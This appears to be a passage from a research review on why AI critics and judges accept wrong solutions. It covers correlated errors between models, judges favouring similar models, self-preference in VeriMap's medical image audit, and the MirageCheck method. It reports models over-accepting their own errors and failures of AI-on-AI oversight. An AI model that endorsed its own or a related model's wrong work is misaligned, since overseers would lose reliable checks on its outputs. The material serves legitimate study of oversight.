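Suppose a critic answers a four-option question itself and accepts a generator's candidate only if the two answers match. If the critic is wrong 30 percent of the time, and the two models' errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, the critic is strict. It accepts only 10 percent of wrong candidates, because it picks the same wrong option in a third of the cases where it errs. It also rejects 30 percent of correct candidates, because its own answer is wrong that often.

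Now suppose the critic errs on 60 percent of the questions the generator gets wrong, and when both err, they pick the same wrong option 60 percent of the time. The critic then accepts 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent of wrong candidates. Out of 100 questions, the generator fails on 30, and the critic fails on 18 of those. The critic's other 12 failures are among the 70 questions the generator got right, so it rejects 12 of 70 correct candidates, or about 17 percent.

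| Errors | Wrong accepted | Correct rejected | $c$ | Verdicts that are right | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 30% | +0.38 | 76% | 94% |
| Shared | 36% | 17% | −0.30 | 77% | 84% |

When the critic shares the generator's mistakes, it goes from being biased toward rejecting solutions to being biased toward accepting them, even though it is just as good at solving problems and its verdicts are about as accurate.

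More generally, let $e_g$ and $e_c$ be the error rates of the generator and the critic. Let $m$ be the share of the generator's failures on which the critic also fails, and $k$ the share of those joint failures on which both give the same wrong answer. Then

$$\text{false acceptance} = mk, \qquad \text{false rejection} = \frac{e_c - m\,e_g}{1 - e_g}.$$

A critic much weaker than the generator will still reject many correct solutions. If the generator errs on 10 percent of questions and the critic on 30 percent, the critic must reject at least 22 percent of correct answers, even if it also fails on every question the generator gets wrong. Shared mistakes therefore favour acceptance most when the critic is about as good as the generator or better.

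### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured $k$ for thousands of pairs of models. It counted only questions that both models got wrong, because two accurate models agree on many questions just by being right. One dataset, from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, had 71 models answering 14,042 questions with four options each. The other, from a Hugging Face leaderboard, had 349 models answering 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

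When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60 percent of the time on HELM and 42 percent of the time on Hugging Face. If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, they would have agreed 33 and 13 percent of the time. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance.

Their other results make it possible to estimate $m$. For pairs from different developers with average accuracy on Helm, the regressions give a $k$ of 0.60. They also estimate that the two models agree on 24 percent of the questions that at least one gets wrong, and on 69 percent of all questions. If both models have the same error rate $e$, then

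$$\frac{mk}{2-m} = 0.24, \qquad 1 - 2e + em(1+k) = 0.69.$$

This gives an $m$ of about 0.57 and an $e$ of about 0.29. A critic that accepted only matching answers would accept about 34 percent of wrong answers and reject about 17 percent of correct ones. These rates are close to those in the invented example.

The same calculation for Hugging Face gives a critic that accepts about 30 percent of wrong answers and rejects about 30 percent of correct ones, so shared mistakes do not always produce a bias toward acceptance. But if the critic's errors were independent of the generator's, it would have accepted only 7 percent of wrong answers and rejected 54 percent of correct ones. These estimates are rough because the calculation uses averages over many pairs as if they described a single pair.

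Models were more likely to share wrong answers if they had the same developer, the same base architecture or a similar size, or if both were more accurate. On Helm, agreement on wrong answers was 2.2 percentage points higher for models from the same developer, and about 13.6 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, the increases were 6.6 points for the same developer, 7.6 for the same architecture and about 5 for higher accuracy.

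A critic can make nearly the same mistakes as a generator from another company. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22 percent of the test, roughly Palmyra's total error rate. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were directly related.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others, which applies the matching-answer critic to real data. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones. A judge marks a correct answer wrong whenever its own answer to the question is wrong. However, a critic can have acceptance bias without overrating the generator. In the invented example with shared errors, 70 percent of answers are correct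 and the critic accepts 68.8 percent, so it slightly underrates the generator, but it accepts wrong answers at twice the rate at which it rejects correct ones.

### Do judges give higher scores to similar models?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that reflects both $m$ and $k$. Their measure, CAPA, compares the agreement between two models with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

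$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the chance that the models give the same answer when each samples from its own probabilities over the options, averaged over questions. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is calculated from each model's average probability for the correct option, with the rest split evenly among the wrong ones. A $\kappa_p$ of zero means that the models agree no more than independent models would, and the maximum is 1. In the invented example, $\kappa_p$ is zero when errors are independent. When errors are shared, the models agree on 68.8 percent of questions, compared with an expected 52 percent, so $\kappa_p$ is 0.35.

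Goel and colleagues then tested nine judges on the work of 39 models. The models answered 8,707 questions twice, once with multiple-choice options and once in their own words. The researchers calculated similarity from the multiple-choice answers, and the judges accepted or rejected the free-text answers without seeing a reference answer. Every judge accepted more answers from models similar to itself, and the correlation between similarity and acceptance averaged 0.84. Models more similar to a judge also tended to be more accurate, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for multiple-choice accuracy.

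That control may be incomplete. Goel and colleagues illustrate the bias with Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers but only 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had higher multiple-choice accuracy (51 against 41 percent). But they report in an appendix that Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models did unusually well on free-text answers. A Qwen judge could therefore give a Qwen model a higher score partly because its free-text answers were better. The correlation also appears for Llama and Ministral judges, to which this objection applies less.

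A judge's score is the share of all answers, right or wrong, that it accepts, so a higher score does not by itself mean more false acceptances. To measure false acceptances, Goel and colleagues had five models with access to the reference answers decide by majority vote which free-text answers were correct. By that standard, the original judges generally accepted too many wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B did so even for weak generators. Qwen2.5-72B rejected weak generators' errors more reliably but was more lenient with stronger generators. The researchers attribute this to growing similarity between models, but stronger generators' errors may also be harder to catch.

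More capable models also made more similar errors. The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both test sets, and the trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. It also seemed to hold for models built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture. If the trend continues, a more capable critic could be better at checking solutions but share more of the generator's errors.

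### Checking one's own work, a relative's or a stranger's

Lu and colleagues compared three arrangements directly. A model judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family, or those of models in other families. They treated base and post-trained versions as separate families. Their 37 models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and belonged to the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 lines. The nine tasks were:

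- school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (AIME)
- Sudoku, matrix multiplication and 3SAT, a type of logic puzzle
- common-sense questions (CSQA) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA)
- general-knowledge questions in science and in social science (from MMLU).

Their main measure, "verifier gain", is the critic's precision minus the generator's accuracy. For critics that accept or reject, it has the same form as the generation-verification gap. To test whether it predicts real improvement, they had 12 of the smaller models generate solutions until a critic accepted one, with a limit of ten attempts. Predicted and actual improvements were closely related, more so with ten attempts than with three.

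Gains from checking were smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked those of other model families. Models that were better at solving problems had higher false acceptance rates for their own and their relatives' solutions, but slightly lower ones for other families' solutions. This pattern fits well with the idea that related models make the same mistakes. A better solver can catch more of other families' errors, but the errors left in its own solutions are ones it has already failed to avoid.

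The differences in gain are harder to interpret, because a weak generator has more room to improve. When a strong model checks its own work, the generator is also strong, while the model's cross-family average includes weaker generators. Some of the advantage of cross-family checking could therefore appear even if critics judged every generator's solutions the same way.

Another reason strong reasoning models gain little from checking themselves, according to Lu and colleagues, is that they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If this checking removes the errors a model can recognize, most of the errors left for a second check will be ones it can't recognize. But the phrases show only that a model wrote about checking, not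 that it caught any errors.

#### Similar solutions and false acceptance

To test the effect of similarity, the researchers converted each solution into an embedding, a numerical summary of its content, and measured how close two models' embeddings were for the same problem. They compared 24 pairs of models from the same family and 108 from different families. In both groups, critics accepted more wrong solutions from generators whose solutions resembled their own. The gain from cross-family checking fell significantly as similarity rose. A different measure, based on the probability the critic assigned to the generator's text, gave results in the same direction.

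But similar solutions do not necessarily contain the same mistakes. They can be similar because they use the same method, reach the same correct answer or have the same style. Each model also appears in many of the pairs, so the 108 pairs are not independent tests. Two strong models may write similar solutions because both are usually right, while the few errors they make are hard to catch. CAPA is better suited to measuring shared mistakes because it accounts for the models' accuracy, but it requires comparable answers, so it does not capture similar reasoning.

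#### Before and after post-training

Post-training made the Qwen models much better at solving problems, but it also made them accept a larger share of their own wrong solutions. Qwen3 models also accepted a larger share of wrong solutions from other models in their family. Both families got better at checking solutions from other families, and Qwen3 improved more. Lu and colleagues attribute these changes mainly to reinforcement learning for reasoning, which both families went through.

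A general habit of agreeing would not explain this pattern well, because it should also have made the models more lenient toward other models' solutions. But the comparison does not isolate one stage of training, and the solutions changed as well as the critics. A post-trained model checking its own solutions judges the output of a stronger generator than its base version did. The cross-family sets also differ slightly, since the base model's set includes its post-trained relatives while the post-trained model's set includes the weaker base versions.

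#### Tasks that allow a separate check

Critics produced the largest gains on Sudoku, 3SAT, GSM8K and AIME, and smaller ones on matrix multiplication and questions that depend on knowledge. In Sudoku, a critic can check a solution against the rules without solving the puzzle, so it does not have to repeat the generator's work or its mistakes. A critic checking a fact from memory largely has to recall an answer and compare. The matching-answer model should therefore describe critics best on factual questions.

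Lu and colleagues attribute the weak results on matrix multiplication to the lack of a shortcut for checking a product. But Freivalds' test is such a shortcut, so a better explanation is that the critics did not use it or did not carry it out reliably.

### Do different critics miss the same errors?

If critics accept the same wrong solutions, adding another critic will do little to catch them. Jain and colleagues found some evidence of this overlap, since about a quarter of the invalid feedback in their experiment passed all fourteen critics. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether critics with different designs would make different mistakes. They compared language models with two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any reasoning. Every judge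 graded the same 5,003 items, which people had already graded. Each item paired a text, such as an essay or dialogue, with one criterion.

The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets and checked how three language models had judged the same items. In 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0 percent), the language model gave the same wrong grade as Jev. The expected rate was 50.3 percent, based on how often each language model gave that wrong grade to other items with the same criterion and human grade. This baseline accounts for judges that are all generally too harsh or too lenient. For the Decider's confident errors, the observed rate was 86.5 percent and the expected rate was 47.9 percent.

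This overlap limits the value of a second opinion. Sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of these language models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the uncertainty cut-off using the test data.

But shared errors can also make critics too harsh. On six of the seven datasets, Jev and all three language models gave lower grades on average than the human raters. If critics all read a criterion too strictly, they will reject the same good work.

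*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found much less overlap. The critics in the study judged whether research reports and records of coding agents' work met 2,458 specific requirements. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap between two models' errors was 16.1 percent for research reports and 20.6 percent for coding. Peng and colleagues conclude that the errors depend more on each model's habits than on how hard the requirements are.

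These figures are low but probably above chance. If overlap means the number of items both models missed divided by the number at least one missed, independent errors at roughly these models' accuracies would give an overlap of only about 4 percent for research reports and 7 percent for coding. Very accurate models would have a modest overlap even if they shared a fair number of mistakes.

Differences in strictness also lower the overlap. On coding, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Claude and Gemini sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were more permissive and Claude was stricter. A strict critic's false rejections can never coincide with a lenient critic's false acceptances, because a false rejection can occur only when the work meets a requirement and a false acceptance only when it doesn't. Two critics could therefore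 accept many of the same bad solutions and still have a low overall overlap. Researchers need to report the overlap for false acceptances separately to show whether critics share the errors that matter for acceptance bias.

The two studies also chose their errors and labels differently. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the most confident errors, while Peng and colleagues counted all errors. Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous requirements, had two groups label every item independently, and resolved the groups' disagreements. Many of Rao and Callison-Burch's labels are averages of subjective ratings. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. In some of these cases, the judges may have agreed on a reasonable grade that differed from the average human one.

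### Why correlated errors do not reveal their cause

Models could make the same mistakes because they learned from the same data. Many developers train on overlapping text from the web, and some train on the output of other companies' models. The Decider, for example, builds on a Qwen model, and its published training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol to label artificial examples. GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same family as Sol, was one of the models that repeated the Decider's errors. But neither this connection nor the higher agreement within families proves that shared training caused the shared errors.

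Differences in question difficulty could produce the same overlap even if the models had nothing in common. Suppose that every model gets the easy half of the questions right and has an independent 60 percent chance of getting each hard question wrong. Each model then gets 30 percent of all questions wrong, but 60 percent of the questions that another model gets wrong. If three quarters of wrong answers are the same tempting option and the rest are split evenly between two others, two models that are both wrong will choose the same answer 59 percent of the time. A critic that accepts only answers matching its own would accept 36 percent of wrong answers and reject 17 percent of correct ones, the same rates as in the first example.

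Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains why more capable models are more alike. Difficulty could still cause the overlap itself, and tempting wrong options could still cause the trend. A weak model may guess at random, while a better one may rule out the absurd options and choose the most plausible wrong one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that neither their measure nor CAPA accounts for some wrong answers being closer to correct than others.

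Wrong answer keys can make models appear to share mistakes when they don't. Suppose two models make independent errors on four-option questions, and the answer key is wrong for 5 percent of the questions. When both models give the true answer to one of those questions, both are marked wrong for the same answer. If each model is truly right 70 percent of the time, they will appear to choose the same wrong answer on 43 percent of the questions both miss. If each is right 90 percent of the time, that figure rises to 78 percent, and CAPA rises from 0.07 to 0.28. Errors in the answer key could therefore explain some of the apparent convergence of capable models.

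Errors in human ratings can also make models' errors look correlated. For a third dataset, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then subtracted a human rating from each model's rating. The differences were strongly correlated between models. But if the human rated a résumé too low, every model's difference for that résumé would be too high, even if the models' own errors were unrelated.

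Which critic to choose depends on why critics and generators make the same mistakes. If shared training is responsible, a critic trained on different data should catch more errors. If the problems are simply hard, that critic may miss the same errors, and a reference answer or a program that checks the result would help more. If the labels are wrong, some of the recorded false acceptances are correct verdicts, and a critic that avoided them would be worse because it would reject correct solutions.

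## Why do critics accept their own mistakes most readily?

A model that checks its own work has the same misconceptions, or *blind spots*, as when it generated the solution. It may also judge the solution more favorably because it is in its own wording. Both could make it accept its own mistakes more readily than those of other models.

Suppose a model misreads an X-ray and places a shadow in the wrong lung. A critic prone to the same mistake will accept that answer no matter who wrote it. If the critic also has *self-preference*, it favours text that it wrote, or that resembles its own, more than the text's quality warrants. It might then accept an error in its own words that it would have caught in someone else's.

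### Every critic judges every model's errors

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with an audit called VeriMap. Six small, open vision-language models, which take images as well as text, answered questions about five sets of medical images. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh conversation, with the image but no reference answer.

On average, the models accepted 71.0 percent of their wrong answers. The paper's averages imply that they also rejected about 19 percent of their correct ones. These rates give a $d'$ of only 0.3, which means the models could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones, and a $c$ of −0.7, which means they leaned toward acceptance.

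These figures don't show whether the models treated their own errors differently from those of other models, so each model also judged the wrong answers of all six without being told which model had written them. This produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers.

Comparing raw acceptance rates would be misleading. A lenient critic accepts many of its own errors because it accepts many errors of any kind, and some generators make errors that are easier to believe. Jin and colleagues separated these influences with a regression. In simplified form, the probability $p$ that critic $j$ accepts a wrong answer by generator $i$ follows

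$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a_j + b_i + d + s_j\,[i=j] + u.$$

Here $a_j$ is the critic's general leniency, $b_i$ is how readily critics in general accept the generator's errors, and $d$ adjusts for the dataset. The bracket equals 1 when the critic wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so $s_j$ is how much more readily the critic accepts its own errors. The last term, $u$, covers random variation between questions, between answers, and in how each critic handles each question. Because it combines fixed and random terms, the equation is a *mixed-effects model*.

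The result for each critic is an odds ratio, $e^{s_j}$. For a critic that accepts half of other models' errors, a ratio of 2.32 would mean accepting 70 percent of its own comparable errors, and a ratio of 8.53 would mean accepting 90 percent. All six ratios were well above 1. The last two columns of the table come from a follow-up experiment and give differences in percentage points.

| Critic | Odds ratio for own errors | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own correct answers |
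|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |

The odds ratios may overstate the effect. A critic's own errors all come from questions it got wrong, while many of other models' errors come from questions the critic got right and could judge more easily. The random term for each critic and question removes some of this difference, but probably not all of it, because the regression assumes that this term is unrelated to who wrote the answer.

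### Models favour their own correct answers too

The follow-up experiment tested whether the models favour their own answers in general. All six models judged each of 1,200 answers, half of them correct. On average, critics accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own correct answers 10.5 points more often than other models' correct ones. The 7.1-point difference between these two gaps has a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.2 to 12.0.

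Jin and colleagues conclude that critics' general preference for their own answers cannot fully explain why they accept their own errors. But Gemma-4 accounts for more than half of the average difference, and Phi-4 shows the opposite pattern. HuatuoGPT's 10-point difference disappears when measured in odds. This model was the most lenient critic, so its acceptance of correct answers may have had little room to rise.

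A blind spot could also explain why critics accept more of their own correct answers, even without self-preference. A critic that accepts only answers matching its own would accept all of its own answers, right or wrong. In the previous section's example with shared errors, such a critic accepted 36 percent of another model's wrong answers and 83 percent of its correct ones. It would therefore accept its own answers more often, by 64 points when they are wrong and 17 points when they are correct. The average result fits this pattern of a larger gap for wrong answers, but only three of the six critics clearly do.

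### Hiding the answer and changing the image

Models usually repeat their mistakes even when they can't see their earlier answers, which suggests that seeing an answer does not fully explain why critics accept it. When Jin and colleagues had the models solve questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, 79.0 percent of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it. In a stricter analysis of 1,503 wrong answers, the models corrected only 8.3 percent, repeated 75.7 percent, and gave another wrong or unclear answer for the rest.

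As a critic, the model accepted about 90 percent of wrong answers. This is the best evidence for a blind spot, because the model had no earlier answer to agree with and no familiar wording to favour. The blind spot also explains why a model checks itself poorly by solving the question again and comparing answers.

But a blind spot doesn't explain all the false acceptances. In another test, Jin and colleagues took 255 answers that Phi-4 had accepted and asked it to judge a different answer to the same question. Phi-4 accepted the second answer too in 73 percent of cases. When one answer was "yes" and the other "no", it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases. A critic that compared each answer with a fixed belief of its own would have rejected one of them. Phi-4 seems to have accepted whatever answer it was given, which fits acceptance by default or a habit of agreeing.

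The researchers also replaced each image with the most similar other image from the same dataset, usually one used for the same type of question. Critics still accepted 66.4 percent of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4 percent of the correct ones. (In a balanced sample reported in the appendix, the figures were 74.3 and 79.6 percent.) Replacing the image therefore changed some verdicts, but nearly as often for correct answers as for wrong ones. When a verdict stayed the same, the critic may still have used the image, since a similar image may show the same disease or organ.

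Marking the relevant region for critics did not help either, because it lowered their acceptance of correct answers (by 6.4 points) almost as much as their acceptance of wrong ones (by 7.6 points).

A small experiment suggests that the critics also had trouble using evidence they were given. Five models judged whether a marked region lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. Only 60.4 percent of the readable verdicts were right when the prompt included the coordinate that settled the question, compared with 54.8 percent without it. A true but irrelevant coordinate did not help.

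### A test that the answer can fail

Jin and colleagues then tried to find a check that would expose a wrong answer without asking the model to solve the whole problem again. Their method, MirageCheck, re-examines only the answers that the critic has accepted, and works in three steps:

1. The model solves the question again without seeing the accepted answer. It then compares the two answers, without the image, and writes a neutral question about what would distinguish them.
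2. In a fresh conversation, the model answers that question from the image, without seeing either answer.
3. The model sees this observation and both answers in random order, and chooses the answer that the observation supports. The critic keeps its acceptance only if the model chooses the original answer.

For example, if the two answers were pneumonia and fluid around the lung, the neutral question might be whether the shadow has a curved upper edge, which would suggest fluid. The second answer helps determine what to look for but isn't itself evidence against the first.

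An early version of this check overturned 23.9 percent of false acceptances and 12.1 percent of correct ones. The table compares the full method with three others, including Andrade and colleagues' two-step method. The error rates are averages across models and datasets, so $d'$ and $c$ are approximate.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
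| Ordinary verdict | 71% | 19% | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Solve again and compare | 90% | 6% | 0.3 | −1.4 |
| Two-step method | 59% | 26% | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| MirageCheck | 45% | 36% | 0.5 | −0.1 |

MirageCheck accepted the fewest wrong answers, although the paper's tables give two figures for its advantage over the two-step method (14.6 and 19.4 points). Most of the reduction in wrong answers accepted, compared with an ordinary verdict, comes from a stricter threshold, as expected for a method that can only overturn acceptances. Balanced accuracy rose from 55 to 60 percent, and moving the ordinary critic's threshold to the same $c$ would have raised it to about 57. MirageCheck therefore slightly improved the critics' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, though balanced accuracy did not improve on MedXpert-QA, one of the five datasets.

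MirageCheck needs about nine requests to the model per answer, and using them for repeated ordinary verdicts instead doesn't work as well. On cases from two datasets where both methods returned a verdict, a majority vote over nine ordinary verdicts accepted 76 percent of wrong answers, compared with 56 percent for MirageCheck. Repetition can average out random mistakes, but not mistakes that the model makes consistently.

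False acceptances can also do harm when a generator uses the critic's feedback to revise its answer. Over five rounds with an ordinary critic, average accuracy fell from 41.2 to 38.6 percent. With MirageCheck, it finished at 41.3 percent, so better checking prevented the decline but led to few corrections.

These numbers may not hold for stronger critics or other subjects, because the models were small, mostly with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, and struggled with medical images. In a comparison of five models, false acceptance rates were 22 to 34 points lower on everyday images. The tendency to accept one's own errors probably extends beyond these models, since Lu and colleagues found related patterns in text models with up to 72 billion parameters. But a larger model might not repeat 79 percent of its errors, especially if it reasoned at length before answering.

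### Recognition and familiarity

In early research on self-preference, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether models favour their own text because they recognize it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, they had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles, and all three tended to prefer their own. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, the models that recognized them better also preferred them more.

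The researchers acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. In a further test, they labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. The swap made no clear difference on the other dataset, or for Llama 2 on either.

Self-recognition is a less likely explanation when a critic sees only one solution. When Panickssery and colleagues showed the models a single summary, only GPT-4 had any real ability to identify its author, and it rarely said that a summary was its own.

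Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that familiarity matters instead. In conversations where people had chosen between responses from GPT-4 and another model, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5 percent when they preferred the other model's.

"Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge" uses low perplexity as the sign that a text is familiar to a model. Most of the models that could be tested favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did, whether or not the model had written them. The paper concludes that models favour their own text because it is familiar. However, perplexity could not be measured for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference.

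Low perplexity can also come from a shared mistake rather than familiar wording. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will assign high probability to a sentence saying so, and may accept the sentence because of that error, whatever its style.

The same problem affects *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), a study of judges comparing responses from their own and other model families. No judge evaluated its own text. Adjusting for how predictable the responses were to each judge reduced the estimated preference for its own family by 61 percent. Awuni and colleagues treat this as an association, not as proof that familiarity causes the preference. Some preference remained after the adjustment, although they measured predictability only on the first 400 characters of each response.

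Models don't always favour their own text, however. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between responses that two other models had rated as about equally good. Eight models favoured their own responses, nine favoured other models' responses, and three showed little bias either way. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own response in both presentation orders 74 percent of the time, compared with only 19 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When comparing two other models' responses, each chose a given response in both orders 42 to 43 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's preference for other models' responses suggests that familiarity doesn't always make a text more appealing.

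### Would another model's wrong answer get the same vote?

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this with mathematics, knowledge and programming questions that have checkable answers. They looked at cases where only the judge or only the other model was right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own solution to a mathematics problem, that solution was correct 96.6 percent of the time.

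When Qwen2.5-72B compared its own wrong solution with a correct one, it chose its own solution 86 percent of the time. On general-knowledge questions the figure was 73 percent. Stronger models made fewer errors but tended to favour their own answers more when they did err. This could be self-preference, but a strong model usually fails only on hard questions, where it may also be unable to recognize the right answer.

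In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility with a control that replaced the judge's own inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model, keeping the question and the better answer the same. If the judge picks the other model's answer just as often as its own, self-preference cannot explain its choice.

They applied the control to four earlier study designs, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and of Chen, Wei and colleagues. Another was *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which had found that a judge's response style and post-training data both affect its self-preference. On average, the control accounted for 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On news summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for inferior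 ones by other models.

The average does not show how much some models differed. On the general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0 percent, 19.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, so nearly a third of its apparent self-preference remained. The remainder was more than a third for Llama-3.3-70B and close to zero for Llama-3.1-8B.

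Roytburg and colleagues attribute the 89.6 percent to evaluator uncertainty: judges vote unreliably on questions they cannot answer. Their control also allows for the other model making the same mistake as the judge. They repeated the analysis using only other models' answers with the same error and got similar but less precise results. If judges favoured their own answers only because of the particular mistake, the remaining preference should have disappeared. So at least some of the larger models may slightly prefer their own text.

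This result also bears on VeriMap, whose regression only partly adjusts for how hard each question is for the critic. But the two experiments can't be compared directly, because Roytburg and colleagues asked judges to choose the better of two answers, while the medical critics decided whether to accept a single answer.

It is also unclear whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length first. Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects with the control in place, and some Qwen models favoured their own answers more after reasoning.

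*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own work. Each model wrote a draft that broke a simple requirement, such as using only capital letters, and a program confirmed that a proposed edit fixed the error. The model that wrote the draft then judged the edit in the same conversation, while a different model judged it in a new one.

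Across 85 drafts by four mid-tier models, models rejected 15.3 percent of the valid edits to their own drafts, while the other models rejected 20.4 percent. This difference of −5.1 points (95 percent confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7) gives no sign that models defended their own drafts. But the other models varied widely in strictness, which could hide an effect of authorship, and the researchers do not rule out effects smaller than about 13 points. The test also measured whether models reject good edits, not whether they accept wrong answers. And it is easy to check whether a text is in capital letters, so a blind spot or a preference for familiar text had little chance to affect the verdict.

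## Which observations would tell the explanations apart?

A critic may accept a wrong solution because it makes the same mistake as the generator, because it responds to how the solution reads, or because it found no flaw. The verdict is the same in each case, so to find the cause, researchers have to change one feature of the solution, the prompt or the critic and see which explanation correctly predicts the result.

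### What each explanation predicts

For each explanation, the table shows how the number of false acceptances should change if that explanation alone applied. It also shows whether the change should appear in $d'$ (the critic's ability to tell correct solutions from wrong ones), $c$ (its bar for acceptance), or both. To measure $d'$ and $c$, researchers must alter correct and wrong solutions in the same way.

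"Name another author" means changing the prompt to credit a solution to an unrelated model instead of to the user or the critic itself. "Swap generator" means replacing the critic's own solutions with solutions from an unrelated model whose errors are equally hard to find.

| Explanation | Make tone assured | Add padding | Hide reasoning | Name another author | Swap generator | Give reference or tool | Reverse question | Add preference training |
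|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface cues | More, $c$ | Same | Fewer, $c$ | Same | Same | Fewer, $d'$ | Same | Unclear |
| Length and formatting | Same | More, $c$ | Fewer, $c$ | Same | Same | Fewer, $d'$ | Same | Unclear |
| Inability to check | Same | More, $d'$ | More, $d'$ | Same | Same | Fewer, $d'$ | Same | Same |
| Acceptance by default | Same | More, both | More, both | Same | Same | Fewer, both | Same | Same |
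| Learned agreement | Same | Same | Same | Fewer, $c$ | Same | Fewer, $d'$ | Fewer or same, $c$ | More, $c$ |
| Shared mistakes | Same | Same | Same | Same | Fewer, both | Fewer, both | Same | Same |
| Self-preference | Fewer, $c$ | Same | Fewer, $c$ | Fewer, $c$ | Fewer, $c$ | Fewer, $d'$ | Same | Unclear |

Preference training might strengthen a model's bias toward confident text, long text or its own style, but none of these explanations requires it to, so those cells are marked "unclear".

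Three of the explanations predict that padding should increase false acceptances, but they predict different effects on correct solutions. A critic that favors longer solutions should accept more correct ones when they are padded. A critic that finds padded work harder to check, but applies the same standard for acceptance, should reject more of them. A critic that accepts any solution in which it finds no fault should accept as many as before, because correct solutions have no flaws for padding to hide. When Moon and colleagues padded programs, Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected far fewer correct ones, as the length explanation predicts.

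Hiding a solution's reasoning from the critic helps to separate reliance on surface cues from acceptance by default. A critic that relies on surface cues should accept less, because it no longer sees a coherent argument, while a critic that accepts unless it finds a flaw should accept more, because it has fewer statements to fault. Cai and colleagues found that most critics were stricter without an explanation, which fits reliance on surface cues, but Chen and colleagues' restaurant critics were more lenient without one.

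The shared-mistake and self-preference explanations both predict that a critic will accept its own errors most readily, as the critics in VeriMap did. Having another model reword the critic's wrong solution can separate the two. A critic that shares the mistake should still accept the reworded solution, while one that favours its own wording should accept it less often.

### Changing the words without changing the solution

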